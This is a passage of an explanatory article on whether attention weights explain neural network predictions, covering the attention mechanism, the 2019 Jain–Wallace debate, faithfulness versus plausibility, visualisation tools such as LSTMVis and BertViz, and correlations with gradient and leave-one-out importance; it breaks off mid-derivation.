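# Interpreting attention weights through feature importance, probing and visualisation

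## What attention weights are and why they are read as explanations

Attention is a mechanism that lets a neural network draw more heavily on some parts of its input than on others. Given a sentence, it assigns each token (a word or piece of a word) a number between 0 and 1, called an attention weight, and mixes the information held at the tokens in those proportions. Large language models and many image and speech systems depend on it. The weights are easy to extract and to display as a heat map, in which each word is shaded by its weight. Such a map seems to show why the network gave its answer, and researchers have published them as explanations for about as long as the mechanism has existed. The practice has been in dispute since 2019, when *Attention is not Explanation* (Jain and Wallace, 2019) rejected it and *Attention is not not Explanation* (Wiegreffe and Pinter, 2019) challenged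 the first paper's argument.

### From hidden states to a weighted sum

Attention came from machine translation. Earlier neural translators encoded the whole source sentence as one vector (a list of numbers) of fixed length and wrote the translation from that, so they did worse on long sentences. In *Neural Machine Translation by Jointly Learning to Align and Translate*, Bahdanau, Cho and Bengio (2014) kept one vector per source word instead, and had the network compute a new weighted mixture of these vectors before writing each word of the translation. On English-to-French test sentences, this raised the BLEU score, a measure of overlap with human translations, from 17.82 to 26.75 for models trained on sentences of up to 50 words. The change was meant to improve translation, but it also produced a readable set of weights.

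The computation starts from hidden states, the vectors that a network holds for each position after mixing in information from other positions. Bahdanau and colleagues obtained theirs by running one recurrent network over the sentence from left to right and another from right to left, then joining the two results at each word.

Attention then needs a query, which represents what the network is working on, for instance the next word of the translation. Each input position supplies a key, which the network compares with the query, and a value vector, which it contributes to the mixture. In the 2014 system, the hidden state of a source word served as both key and value. *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced the transformer, the architecture that most large language models still follow. A transformer produces queries, keys and values separately, by multiplying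 hidden states by three learned matrices.

A scoring function compares the query with each key and returns a raw number, the attention score. Bahdanau and colleagues used a small neural network for this, a method that later writers call additive attention:

$$s_j = v^\top \tanh(W q + U h_j)$$

Here $q$ is the query, $h_j$ is the hidden state at position $j$, and $W$, $U$ and $v$ hold numbers that the network learns in training. The function tanh presses each entry of the summed vector into the range between −1 and 1. Vaswani and colleagues used the dot product, which multiplies query and key entry by entry and adds up the products:

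$$s_j = \frac{q \cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d_k}}$$

The divisor is the square root of $d_k$, the number of entries in a key. If the entries of the query and key are independent, with mean 0 and variance 1, their dot product has variance $d_k$, so with 64 entries an undivided score of 8 or −8 would not be unusual. Scores that far apart give weights very close to 0 or 1, and Vaswani and colleagues suspected that this left almost no signal for training.

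The softmax function converts the scores into weights. It takes the exponential of each score and divides it by the total:

$$\alpha_j = \frac{\exp(s_j)}{\sum_i \exp(s_i)}$$

Take three positions with scores 2, 1 and 0. Their exponentials are 7.39, 2.72 and 1, which add up to 11.11, and the weights come to about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The network then multiplies each value vector by its weight and adds the results. If the three value vectors are (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1), the output is about (0.76, 0.33). For all queries at once, with the queries, keys and values stacked as rows of the matrices $Q$, $K$ and $V$, the scaled dot-product version reads:

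$$\text{Attention}(Q, K, V) = \text{softmax}\left(\frac{QK^\top}{\sqrt{d_k}}\right)V$$

Attention weights depend only on the differences between scores, so scores of 12, 11 and 10 would have produced the same weights as 2, 1 and 0. Each weight is a share of the total for one query, so a position's weight can fall because another position's score rose, even if nothing changed at its own. Because the weights must sum to 1, some positions receive weight even if none holds anything useful.

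### The recurrent classifier and the transformer

Most of the experiments in the 2019 dispute used a small network with a single attention layer. In Wiegreffe and Pinter's version, a BiLSTM (a recurrent network that reads the text in both directions) produces the hidden states, one layer of additive attention combines them in a weighted sum, and an output layer turns that sum into a prediction, such as whether a film review is positive or negative. Reviews in the IMDb collection average 179 tokens, so a typical review yields about 179 weights, one per token. Everything that reaches the output layer has passed through that one weighted sum, which makes this network a comparatively favourable case for reading attention weights as explanations.

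A transformer has many sets of attention weights instead of a single gate. Each attention layer runs several attention computations, called heads, in parallel, each with its own learned matrices, and joins their outputs. For each input, a head produces a table of weights called an attention map. The original model had 8 heads per attention layer and 18 attention layers, 6 in the part that reads the source sentence and 12 in the part that writes the translation, so it produced 144 attention maps for one translated sentence. Other layers, which process each position separately, sit between the attention layers.

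The transformer also has residual connections, which add each layer's input to its output. The vector at a position therefore passes to the next layer at the same position whatever weights the heads assign, so a position with low weights everywhere in one layer remains part of the computation. For these reasons, a result from BiLSTM classifiers does not establish whether attention weights explain a transformer's predictions, and Jain and Wallace restricted their main conclusion to recurrent models.

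In both settings, though, attention weights apply to hidden states, not words. Bahdanau and colleagues wrote that each of their vectors contains information about the entire sentence, with a strong focus on the words around its position. In "what a waste of time", the vector for "waste" therefore also contains information about the neighbouring words. Shading the word "waste" shows the vector's weight as if it belonged to the word alone.

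In a deep transformer, the vector at a word's position can come to represent something very different from the word itself. *HeadVis* (Luger, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) reports an example from Claude 3.5 Haiku, a language model made by the researchers' employer, Anthropic. In a text about a trip to Zambia, one head gave a weight of 0.87 from "Ivory" (in "Ivory Coast") to the word "a" in a remark about having had a real laugh. This makes no sense as a link between the two words. The researchers found that an earlier head had taken information from "chikumbuso", the name of a Zambian nonprofit, and written it into the vector at "a". The later head seems to respond to places that do not belong together, and it was in part reacting to Zambia. When the researchers replaced "Ivory Coast" with "Zambia", the weight on "a" dropped to 0.08. They do not claim to understand this head fully, but the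 drop makes it hard to believe that the head was responding to the word "a" itself.

### How the weights came to be offered as explanations

Attention weights have been read as measures of importance since the mechanism was introduced. Bahdanau and colleagues drew the weights for several translated sentences as heat maps and wrote that a weight reflects how important a source position is in generating the next word. Vaswani and colleagues mentioned as a "side benefit" that self-attention, in which the queries, keys and values all come from the same text, might make models more interpretable.

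Li, Monroe and Jurafsky (2016) give the best-known statement of this view in *Understanding Neural Networks through Representation Erasure*, where they write that attention "provides an important way to explain the workings of neural models". Jain and Wallace quote these words as a summary of the common view, but leave out the second half of the sentence, which limits the claim to tasks where parts of the output line up with parts of the input, such as translation and summarisation.

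That limit matters because a French word in a translation usually has an English counterpart, so one can check whether the weight landed on it, while the label "negative" has no counterpart in a film review. Jain and Wallace had the impression that researchers seldom stressed interpretability in translation, where attention was most common. Their own examples of treating attention as an explanation, and their own experiments, come mostly from classification and question answering. By then, researchers had extended the claim well beyond the tasks for which Li and colleagues made it. Jain and Wallace add that one of them had earlier presented attention as a source of interpretability.

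Attention weights are still read as measures of importance, despite the dispute over that reading. Brauwers and Frasincar (2022), in *A General Survey on Attention Mechanisms in Deep Learning*, describe each weight as a direct indication of how important a feature vector is relative to the others. On their account, the importance belongs to a vector, which may be the output of a recurrent network, so calling the corresponding word important requires a further inference. Chaszczewicz (2023), in *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?*, traces the use of highlighted weights through papers from 2015 to 2020 and calls "importance" in this sense ill-defined. She also notes that the input to an attention module need not be the input to the model.

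The intuition behind reading attention weights as explanations is reasonable. Many explanation methods are applied from outside to a trained model, whereas attention weights are part of the model's own calculation. The network learns to produce them during training and multiplies the value vectors by them, so a position with weight 0 contributes nothing to that head's output for that query. For these reasons, some researchers have called attention "inherently interpretable". Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) argue in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* that this claim, like any other, should be verified before it is trusted.

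### Four questions that one heat map may have to answer

People bring different questions to an attention map, and the weights are not equally informative about all of them.

- **Where does the head read from?** The weights answer this exactly, as long as "where" means positions and the hidden states at those positions.
- **What does it pass on?** This depends on the value vectors and on the learned matrix that carries them into the head's output.
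- **Why does it read there?** The answer lies in the queries and keys, and in whatever earlier layers put into them.
- **Which inputs caused the output?** This concerns the whole network, with its other heads, its other layers and the residual connections. To find out, one has to change something and observe what happens to the output.

*Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen et al., 2025) shows that knowing where a model attends may explain little without knowing why it attends there. Kamath and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku a text that mentions a visit to Aunt Sally and breaks off at a second "Aunt", and the model continued with "Sally". An earlier analysis of the same prompt had found a strong link from the first "Sally" to the output, which amounts to saying that the model wrote "Sally" because it attended to "Sally". Kamath and colleagues do not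 consider that a useful explanation, since it leaves open why the weight went to this token rather than another.

Their method relies on the fact that a transformer's attention score, before the softmax, is a product of two vectors, each a linear function of a hidden state. If the hidden states can be written as sums of features (directions that stand for something recognisable, such as "first name"), the score becomes a sum of terms, one for each pair of a query feature and a key feature. In the Aunt Sally text, the large terms came from two kinds of match, one that raised the heads' scores for names of any sort and one that raised them for names of aunts and uncles in particular. When the researchers suppressed the feature for names of aunts and uncles on the key side of these heads, the model stopped repeating "Sally" and offered generic names for aunts. As Kamath and colleagues acknowledge,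 the method explains scores but not the full weight, which also depends on the scores of all the competing positions.

In a head from the same model that responds to rhyme, the reason for attending to a token differs even more from the information passed on. Luger and colleagues observed that at "gleam" the head gave weight to the line break after "dream". It did so because of the sound, since the key carried a feature for a line break after an "ee" vowel. The head then passed on information about the line break, which favours another line break as the next token. Someone who sees only the attention map would see weight on the line break and have to guess that the word before it mattered.

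Why models attend to particular tokens has become a separate line of research. For example, *Pinpointing Attention-Causal Communication in Language Models* (Franco and Crovella, 2025) looks for the features that a model writes into tokens and that cause later heads to attend to them. The 2019 dispute was mostly about causes. Jain and Wallace asked whether the weights indicate why a model made its prediction, a far stronger demand than showing where one layer took its information from.

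### Faithful and plausible explanations

A heat map can also succeed or fail as an explanation in two senses. Jacovi and Goldberg call an explanation plausible if it convinces people, and faithful if it accurately represents how the model reached its prediction. An explanation can have either property without the other. For example, a network trained on human-written explanations could write a fluent justification for each of another network's outputs. The text may persuade everyone who reads it, but nothing guarantees that it has any connection to what the other network did. Conversely, a complete printout of a network's arithmetic would be perfectly faithful but would not convince people.

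A useful explanation is not necessarily faithful either. Jacovi and Goldberg describe a hypothetical system that highlights random content words when its prediction is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users find the maps with content words more convincing, rely on those predictions more, and make better decisions, yet none of the maps shows how the model reached its prediction. Mistaking a plausible explanation for a faithful one is most dangerous when someone acts on the explanation itself. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with a plausible but unfaithful explanation, and believes the explanation gives the model's actual basis for the prediction.

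Attention maps are easily mistaken for faithful explanations because they often shade the words that a human reader would have chosen. Bahdanau and colleagues reported that their alignments agreed well with intuition. Such agreement is a fair check on whether a translation system pairs words sensibly, but it is weak evidence about why a classifier chose a label, because people cannot tell by inspection whether an explanation is faithful. As Jacovi and Goldberg remark, people who already understood the model would not need the explanation.

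Tests of faithfulness have to rely on assumptions. Some researchers assume that two models with the same predictions reason in the same way, so an explanation method fails if it explains them differently. Others expect similar explanations when inputs and outputs are similar. Heat maps in particular rely on the assumption that each part of the input contributes separately to the prediction, so erasing the most strongly shaded words should change it. Jacovi and Goldberg set out these assumptions without endorsing them. This last assumption is doubtful for any network in which "not" can reverse the effect of "good".

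Researchers also disagree about how strict the standard for an explanation should be. Wiegreffe and Pinter hold that attention weights can provide *an* explanation without being *the* only one, and that the whole dispute depends on what one means by "explanation". Jacovi and Goldberg think it is unproductive to label a method simply faithful or unfaithful, because every explanation simplifies and will be wrong for some input. They would rather ask how faithful a method is for a given model, task or group of inputs. There is still no agreed way to measure that. According to the thesis *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), the available tests are proxies that rest on different assumptions, and their results can differ from one task or model to the next.

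## Visual analysis of recurrent networks and transformers

Research on what a network has learned often begins with visualisation. Researchers colour a text according to values from the network's hidden states or attention weights, look for a familiar pattern and guess what the values represent. These visualisations are more useful for forming hypotheses than for testing them.

### Single cells in recurrent networks

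Karpathy, Johnson and Fei-Fei (2015), in *Visualizing and Understanding Recurrent Networks*, trained networks to predict the next character of a text. Some learned from *War and Peace*, which has about 3.3 million characters, and others from 6.2 million characters of Linux source code. The analysis centred on the LSTM (long short-term memory), a recurrent network that carries a set of memory cells from one character to the next. Each cell updates as follows:

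$$c_t = f_t \, c_{t-1} + i_t \, g_t$$

The gates $f_t$ and $i_t$ lie between 0 and 1 and control how much of the old value the cell keeps and how much of the new content $g_t$ it adds. If $f_t$ stays near 1 and $i_t$ near 0, the cell holds its value for a long time. These networks had no attention layer, so they had to carry information from earlier in the text this way.

Karpathy and colleagues coloured each character by the value of one cell. One cell started high at the beginning of a line and fell with every character until the next line break, in effect measuring line length. Other cells switched on inside quotation marks or comments, or rose with the indentation of the code. The quotation cell stayed on for about 230 characters, although training passed error signals back over only 100. The researchers suspect that such cells first develop on short passages and then work on longer ones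 too.

In addition to its visualisations, *Visualizing and Understanding Recurrent Networks* compares the LSTM with a simpler model that sees only the last 20 characters. The simpler model did worse on characters that require a longer memory, such as closing brackets and the line breaks that come about every 70 characters in *War and Peace*. On closing braces in the Linux code, the two models performed almost equally well when the opening brace was at most 20 characters back, but the LSTM did better at longer distances. This is good evidence that the LSTM keeps track of brackets and line length, but it doesn't show that the network depends on the particular cell visualised. Testing that would require changing the cell's value and seeing whether the prediction changes.

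Karpathy and colleagues show several interpretable cells, including one that detects quotations, but don't say what share of all cells are interpretable. Another of their plots is less striking but avoids selecting examples, because it includes every gate and records how often each gate's value was below 0.1 or above 0.9. Several forget gates ($f_t$ in the formula) were open almost all the time. Gates in the first layer seldom took extreme values, which the researchers struggled to explain.

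Later work suggests that readable cells are exceptions. Strobelt, Gehrmann and colleagues (2016), in *LSTMVis*, report that single entries of the hidden vector rarely had a clear meaning in text or biological data, except for those that tracked quotes, brackets and commas. Single entries were easier to interpret in a network trained on 219,000 chords from rock and pop songs, which have a more regular structure than prose. There, single entries switched on at the start of a common chord progression and off when it resolved.

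### Searching for a pattern of hidden states

If single entries seldom mean anything, it makes sense to look at groups of them. In LSTMVis, the user marks a stretch of text, such as "a little prince", and sets a threshold $\ell$. The tool picks out the entries that stay at or above the threshold throughout the stretch. The user can narrow this set, $S_1$, by requiring that the entries be below the threshold just before or just after. For other stretches in the data, running from position $a$ to position $b$, the tool then collects the corresponding set:

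$$S_2 = \{c : h_{t,c} \geq \ell \text{ for all } a \leq t \leq b\}$$

Here $h_{t,c}$ is entry $c$ of the hidden vector at position $t$. The tool ranks the stretches by how many entries $S_1$ and $S_2$ share, breaks ties in favor of those with fewer extra entries, and displays the top 50. Labels such as parts of speech can appear beside them.

In a network trained on newspaper text, the researchers marked the phrase "a very marked improvement". All the matches were noun phrases, though they began with different words. When the researchers marked a stretch starting with "has invited", the matches were verb phrases. The network was trained only to predict the next word, so these results suggested that it had also learned to distinguish noun phrases from verb phrases.

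Strobelt and colleagues state that the tool cannot confirm or refute such a hypothesis. They therefore computed $S_1$ for every noun phrase and verb phrase in a labelled part of the corpus and projected the results onto a plane, where the two kinds of phrase separated. This is much better evidence than one well-chosen phrase, but it does not show whether the network uses the distinction when it predicts a word.

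### Tracing a translation error

Much the same group later built *Seq2Seq-Vis* (Strobelt, Gehrmann and colleagues, 2018), a tool for translation models with attention. It divides translation into five stages. The model encodes the source sentence, represents the translation written so far, applies attention, assigns probabilities to possible next words, and searches for the best complete sentence. The tool displays each stage, so a user can look for the stage where an error arose.

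In their main example, a German sentence meaning "The longest journeys begin, when it gets dark in the streets" was translated as "The longest journey begins, when it gets to the streets", which leaves out "dunkel" (dark). The attention map showed a very strong link to "dunkel" just where "dark" should have come next, so the error did not come from the attention layer giving the word too little weight. Instead, the model gave "to" a slightly higher probability than "dark", and the search kept too few alternatives to retain "dark". When the user forced the model to write "dark" at that point, the translation was correct.

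The attention map helped here by ruling out one cause of the error. It also shows that a source word can receive a very large weight and still not be reflected in the output.

Seq2Seq-Vis also lets the user change the attention weights. The user selects an output word and clicks on the input positions that should receive more weight, and the model recomputes its output. Strobelt and colleagues demonstrate this on a small model that converts dates into a standard format, where the weight for the last digits of a year was split between an 8 and a 9. Users can thus test a guess directly, but only on one example at a time.

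### Heat maps against word alignments

Researchers can check attention maps in translation by comparing them with links that people have marked between source words and their translations. Ghader and Monz (2017), in *What does Attention in Neural Machine Translation Pay Attention to?*, used 508 German–English sentence pairs with 10,534 of these links. They trained two recurrent translation systems on 4.2 million other sentence pairs. One computed attention separately for each word, while the other fed the result of each attention step into the next, a method called input feeding.

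Ghader and Monz linked each word of the translation to the source word with the largest attention weight. They then computed the alignment error rate, which would be 0 if these links agreed fully with the human ones. It was 0.60 for the simpler system and 0.37 for the one with input feeding, compared with 0.31 for GIZA++, a program built to align words. The error rates of the two common attention designs therefore differed more from each other than the better one did from that of GIZA++.

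The largest attention weight doesn't show how the rest of the attention is spread. On average, 54% of the weight fell on the source words that people had linked to the word being written. The share was 73% for numbers and 68% for nouns, but only 49% for verbs and 36% for particles such as "up" and "off". People had linked verbs to 1.2 source words on average, against 1.1 for nouns, so extra counterparts alone don't explain the lower share for verbs.

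Ghader and Monz argue that much of the remaining weight is useful. In the system with input feeding, attention for verbs departed from the human links almost twice as far as attention for nouns, yet the system predicted verbs better. Of the weight for verbs that fell on unlinked words, 16% went to adverbs and negations, and subjects, objects and auxiliary verbs received 9% each. All of these can affect a verb's translation. But another 14% went to punctuation, and for conjunctions that figure was 28%, which is harder to explain as helpful context. Verbs may also be easier to predict for reasons unrelated to attention, for example because the words already written narrow the choice. Ghader and Monz did not test whether removing the extra weight made the translations worse.

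Koehn and Knowles (2017), in *Six Challenges for Neural Machine Translation*, made a similar comparison in six translation directions. They used the output of fast-align, another alignment program, as the reference, so some of the disagreements may be fast-align's mistakes.

| Translation direction | Largest weight on the word linked by fast-align | Share of all weight on linked words |
|---|---|---|
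| English to German | 77.2% | 63.2% |
| Czech to English | 78.0% | 63.3% |
| English to Czech | 76.1% | 59.7% |
| Russian to English | 72.5% | 65.0% |
| English to Russian | 73.4% | 64.1% |
| German to English | 14.9% | 16.0% |

The attention map was a fair guide to which source and target words correspond in five translation directions, but it was almost always wrong from German to English. In Koehn and Knowles's example sentence, all the attention links appear to be off by one position, as if the system translated each word by reading its neighbour. The translations were still good. Koehn and Knowles knew of no intuitive explanation, and they had seen an equally large mismatch under other data conditions.

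The hidden states may offer a partial explanation. Koehn and Knowles point out that each source vector in these systems carries information from the whole sentence, so the vector next to a word may contain what the system needs to translate it. A consistent shift would then be harmless, though they did not test this. Anyone who read the German–English map as a list of word pairs would still have been misled, and the quality of the translations would not have revealed the mistake.

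### From one map to hundreds

These translation systems produced one set of weights for each output word. The larger version of BERT, a transformer that Google introduced in 2018 for analysing text, produces 384 attention maps for every input, because it has 24 layers with 16 heads each. *A Multiscale Visualization of Attention in the Transformer Model* (Vig, 2019) presents BertViz, a tool that shows these maps at three levels of detail, both for BERT and for GPT-2, a text generator from OpenAI.

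The head view draws lines between tokens, with thicker lines for larger weights. The model view shows every head in every layer as a thumbnail, so a user can scan for unusual shapes. For instance, someone studying how BERT compares two sentences can look for the cross-hatched thumbnails of heads that link one sentence to the other. The neuron view shows the query and key vectors used to compute the weights, entry by entry, together with the products of matching entries, which add up to the dot product.

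Several attention patterns recur across heads. In some heads, each token gives most of its weight to the one before it. *Analyzing the Structure of Attention in a Transformer Language Model* (Vig and Belinkov, 2019) shows such a head in GPT-2. Other heads spread their weight almost evenly over the preceding words. Many give a large weight to the first token, or in BERT to the marker that separates sentences, regardless of the text's content. Vig interprets the weight on the first token as "null attention", a place for unneeded weight, and later researchers call such positions attention sinks. Some heads also link the items of a list, or an opening bracket with its closing one.

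One GPT-2 head shows how a user can form a hypothesis from a visual pattern. Its attention weights fell steadily with distance from the current token. In the neuron view, the query vectors were nearly identical for all tokens except the first, which suggests that the head's attention depended little on the content of the text. Only a small number of vector entries had query-key products that also shrank with distance. If those entries cause the pattern, changing them should change how quickly the weights fall. Vig proposes this as a way to control the model but does not try it.

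His example of social bias is easier to over-interpret. Vig gave GPT-2 the sentence "The doctor asked the nurse a question", followed by either "She" or "He". The model's continuations implied that "She" was the nurse and "He" was the doctor. One head gave a large weight from "She" to "nurse", but gave more weight from "He" to "doctor". Vig calls this head a potential source of the bias, and the evidence supports no stronger claim. The small GPT-2 model has 144 heads, and the text up to and including the pronoun has nine tokens. If every head put its largest weight on one of these tokens at random, about 16 heads would choose "nurse" after "She", and about two of those would also choose "doctor" after "He". Real heads don't behave randomly, but the calculation shows how easily a search through many heads can find a match. Switching the head off would test more directly whether it contributes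 to the bias.

### Looking at what the head reads

An attention map shows which positions attend to which, but not what the vectors at those positions contain. Hoover, Strobelt and Gehrmann (2019) warn in *exBERT* that reading attention patterns without understanding those vectors can lead to faulty interpretations. Their tool combines an attention view with a search. When the user selects a token, the tool finds the 50 tokens in an annotated text with the most similar vectors. It can also search by the output of one or more heads, so the user can compare what the heads pass on.

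The annotated text in their demonstration was *The Wizard of Oz*, and the test sentence was "The girl ran to a local pub to escape the din of her city." They hid the word "escape" from BERT and followed the vector at the empty position from layer to layer. In an early layer, the closest matches were mostly punctuation marks and words such as "the". Some verbs appeared at layer 5, and by layer 6 verbs clearly dominated. The attention map alone would not have revealed this shift, since at the early layer it showed only that the empty position gave its largest weight to itself.

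Hoover and colleagues also searched by head output. At layer 5, many heads gave their largest weight to "din", the direct object of the hidden verb. In 18 of the 50 matches, the corresponding word was also a direct object, so the layer seemed to have picked up this grammatical relation, but no single head detected it. When they selected the six heads with the most weight on "din", the matches were mostly objects of prepositions. Combining heads 6 and 9 recovered the relation, although the pair did not separate it from the relation between an article and its noun. Of these two, only head 9 was among the six a user would have chosen from the map.

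An attention head with a simple pattern can also carry more information than a label such as "next-word head" suggests, because the label mainly describes where the head reads. One of BERT's early heads always points to the next word, and all 50 matches for it showed the same behaviour. But when the search started from the preposition "of", the matches also tended to be prepositions, and the words after them tended to be possessives such as "his" or "her".

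The search returns 50 matches even if nothing in the book is very similar. The matches may also reflect how common a kind of word is. Hoover and colleagues observe that punctuation marks and words such as "the" are the most common tokens in English, and conclude that the vector held no meaningful linguistic information at that early layer. A result like the 18 direct objects is therefore hard to judge without knowing how many would turn up by chance.

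In *VisBERT*, Van Aken and Löser (2020) visualise word vectors instead of attention weights. They show how the vectors for the words of a question and a text move relative to one another from layer to layer as BERT processes a question. They report distinct phases that resemble the steps of older language-processing systems, and they also use the visualisation to examine wrong answers.

*AttentionViz* (2023) addresses another limit of the single attention map, which covers only one input. It places a head's queries and keys in a shared space so that users can look for patterns across many inputs at once. The paper calls the result an "attention atlas" and applies it to BERT, GPT-2 and ViT, a transformer for images. Unlike a single heat map, this view can show that a pattern is common. But it reduces high-dimensional vectors to a few dimensions, so the distances on the screen are approximate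 and users still have to check the actual weights.

### Attention maps for images

A vision transformer cuts an image into square patches and treats each one as a token. Many models add another token, whose final vector is used to classify the image. The usual visualisation overlays this token's attention weights for the patches on the image as bright and dark areas. When the bright area follows the outline of a dog, a viewer may naturally conclude that the model used that area to recognise the dog.

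In some large models, the bright spots in attention maps fall on empty sky or a plain wall. Darcet, Oquab and colleagues (2023), in *Vision Transformers Need Registers*, traced these spots to a small number of background patches with unusually large vectors. These vectors held less information than others about their own part of the image and more about the whole image. They concluded that the models were using uninformative patches as storage for other computations. They then trained models with a few extra tokens, called registers, that belong to no part of the image. The large vectors disappeared from the patches, and the maps became much cleaner.

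As with the word "a" in the text about Zambia, the weight is on that position, but the vector there no longer represents that part of the image. Retraining with registers supports the storage explanation much better than the maps could. The cleaner maps may still be incomplete explanations, because an overlay cannot show tokens that lie outside the image and so omits any weight on the registers.

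### How a picture can mislead

Colour scales often make attention weights hard to compare. In a film review of 179 tokens, equal weights would be about 0.0056 each, and the largest weight might be 0.02. If the software gives the darkest shade to the largest weight in each text, that word looks exactly like a word with a weight of 0.9 in another review. A fixed scale from 0 to 1 avoids this, but if the first token has a weight of 0.9, all the other words look blank, even though some of them may have ten times the weight of others.

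In *LSTMVis*, Strobelt and colleagues gave up heat maps of hidden states partly because colour conveys exact values poorly. They drew the values as lines instead, so that height showed size. Software may also hide small values to keep a picture readable. For example, Seq2Seq-Vis leaves out the links in the lowest quarter of the attention distribution for each output word.

Averaging over heads causes other errors. If one head out of twelve gives a name a weight of 0.96 and the rest give it nothing, the average is 0.08, and the name barely shows on the map. If six heads give all their weight to the first token and six give all of it to the previous one, the average shows an even split that occurs in none of them. Reading heads one at a time avoids these errors but can miss relations such as the one Hoover and colleagues found at layer 5, which appeared only when they combined two heads.

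Papers print maps that illustrate a point, and readers rarely learn how many others the researchers looked at first. Interactive tools should help, since anyone can try a new sentence, but people may not do so. After 300 days online, only about 10% of visitors to the LSTMVis website had tried its demonstration, and most of them used the datasets from the introductory video without exploring further. A more dependable safeguard is to form a hypothesis from a few examples and then count how often it holds on texts chosen in advance, as in the comparisons with word alignments.

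### Displays for large language models

Large models produce too many attention maps for anyone to inspect them all. A language model with 80 layers of 64 heads would produce 5,120 maps for one input. If the input has 1,000 tokens and each token can attend only to itself and earlier tokens, each map has about 500,000 entries. A grid of thumbnails, already crowded with 384 heads, is of little use for a model of this size.

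Tools for generative models have added ways to move between levels of detail. *Visual Analytics for Generative Transformer Models* (2023) describes a system for exploring both a model and a collection of texts in this way. It evaluates the system with three case studies and leaves larger pretrained models to future work. Case studies are the usual evidence for such tools, though *AttentionViz* also includes expert feedback. This evidence shows that a specialist can find something interesting, but controlled studies with people are needed to measure how often users draw a wrong conclusion.

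The work on Claude 3.5 Haiku from 2025 and 2026 still uses attention maps, but mainly to decide where to look. Luger and colleagues combine the weights with information about what a head responds to and what it passes on. Kamath and colleagues break attention scores into contributions from pairs of features, much as the neuron view in BertViz breaks them into contributions from single entries of the query and key. Those entries usually have no meaning a person could name, but feature pairs let a user state a hypothesis in words before testing it.

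## Comparing attention weights with measures of feature importance

A heat map of attention weights ranks the words of a text. One can test this ranking by comparing it with feature importance, a measure of how much each word affects the network's output. Jain and Wallace began their case against attention as explanation with this comparison. They reasoned that if attention weights explain a prediction faithfully, the weights should correlate with feature importance.

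### Gradients, deletions and rank agreement

Gradient importance is the rate at which the output changes when one alters an input very slightly. The network receives each word as a long list with one entry per vocabulary word, 1 for the word present and 0 for all the others. If $x_t$ is the entry that equals 1 at position $t$ and $\hat{y}$ is the output, the word's importance is:

$$g_t = \left|\frac{\partial \hat{y}}{\partial x_t}\right|$$

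To measure the leave-one-out importance of word $t$, the researcher deletes it, runs the network again and records the total variation distance (TVD), which is half the sum of the absolute differences between the old and new output probabilities. If deleting "waste" lowers the probability of "negative" from 0.99 to 0.90 and raises that of "positive" from 0.01 to 0.10, the importance of "waste" is 0.09.

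Kendall's tau measures how well two rankings agree. It takes every pair of words and checks whether both rankings put the same word first. With $C$ pairs in agreement, $D$ in disagreement and $n$ words, and leaving ties aside:

$$\tau = \frac{C - D}{n(n-1)/2}$$

Kendall's tau is 1 for identical rankings, −1 for opposite rankings and about 0 for unrelated ones. If attention ranks four words as "dull", "film", "truly", "a", and deletion ranks them as "dull", "truly", "film", "a", five of the six pairs are in the same order and one is reversed, so tau is (5 − 1)/6, or 0.67.

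When Jain and Wallace computed gradients, they treated the attention weights as constants, so the gradient leaves out any effect a word has by shifting the weights. They argue that someone looking at a heat map would naturally ask how much the output would change if a word changed slightly while the attention stayed as shown. Leave-one-out includes the effect of shifting weights, because the network recomputes them after each word is deleted.

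### The correlations

Jain and Wallace used seven binary classification datasets, four datasets of questions about a text, and SNLI, in which the network decides whether one sentence follows from another. For each, they trained a BiLSTM with attention and, for comparison, a network with what they call an averaging encoder. This encoder processes each word separately, so the vector at each position depends only on the word there. The attention layer then combines the vectors as usual. The simpler network classified about as well as the BiLSTM but was much worse at answering questions.

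The table gives the mean tau between attention weights and importance for a selection of the data. Where a cell has two numbers, there is one for each class.

| Data | Average length in tokens | Gradient, BiLSTM | Gradient, averaging encoder | Leave-one-out, BiLSTM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST (sentences from film reviews) | 19 | 0.40, 0.38 | 0.69, 0.69 | 0.34, 0.33 |
| IMDb (whole film reviews) | 179 | 0.37, 0.37 | 0.65, 0.66 | 0.30, 0.31 |
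| 20 Newsgroups (baseball or hockey) | 115 | 0.08, 0.13 | 0.65, 0.66 | 0.05, 0.14 |
| AG News (world or business) | 36 | 0.42, 0.35 | 0.77, 0.75 | 0.35, 0.32 |
| Hospital summaries (diabetes or not) | 1,858 | 0.47, 0.38 | 0.68, 0.68 | 0.44, 0.38 |
| CNN (questions about news) | 761 | 0.20 | 0.48 | 0.16 |
| bAbI 2 (questions needing two facts) | 67 | 0.17 | 0.84 | 0.11 |

On IMDb, a tau of 0.37 means that attention and gradients put about 68% of word pairs in the same order, compared with 50% expected by chance. With the averaging encoder, they agree on about 83%. On 20 Newsgroups, the smallest collection, the BiLSTM's attention weights had almost no relation to either measure of importance, although the network classified the texts well, with an F1 score (a combined measure of precision and recall) of 0.94.

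Statistical significance is a poor guide to how strongly attention weights correlate with feature importance. The correlation was significant for nearly every IMDb review but for only 59% of the negative SST sentences, even though the average tau was slightly higher on SST. IMDb reviews are longer and so contain more pairs of tokens to compare, which means that even a weak correlation can be significant.

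Jain and Wallace suggest that attention weights agree better with feature importance when a few words strongly indicate the label, as in tweets about adverse drug reactions or summaries for patients with diabetes. Their averages only partly support this. The mean tau between attention weights and leave-one-out scores was higher for tweets in the drug-reaction class (0.40) than for other tweets (0.29), but lower for the diabetes summaries (0.38) than for those without the diagnosis (0.44).

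### Why the encoder matters

Jain and Wallace suspected that attention weights correlated weakly with feature importance because the BiLSTM's hidden states mix information from different words. A short derivation shows how this mixing weakens the correlation.

For two-way classification, the network computes

$$\hat{y} = \sigma(z), \qquad z = \theta \cdot \sum_s \alpha_s h_s$$

where $\alpha_s$ is the attention weight at position $s$, $h_s$ the hidden state there, $\theta$ the vector of numbers in the output layer, and $\sigma$ a function that turns the total into a probability. With the weights fixed, the gradient with respect to one hidden state is:

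$$\frac{\partial \hat{y}}{\partial h_t} = \alpha_t \, \sigma'(z) \, \theta$$

Only $\alpha_t$ differs between positions, so ranking the hidden states by the length of this gradient gives the same order as ranking them by attention weight, whatever the encoder.

The difference arises on the way back to the words. In the averaging encoder, word $t$ affects only $h_t$, so

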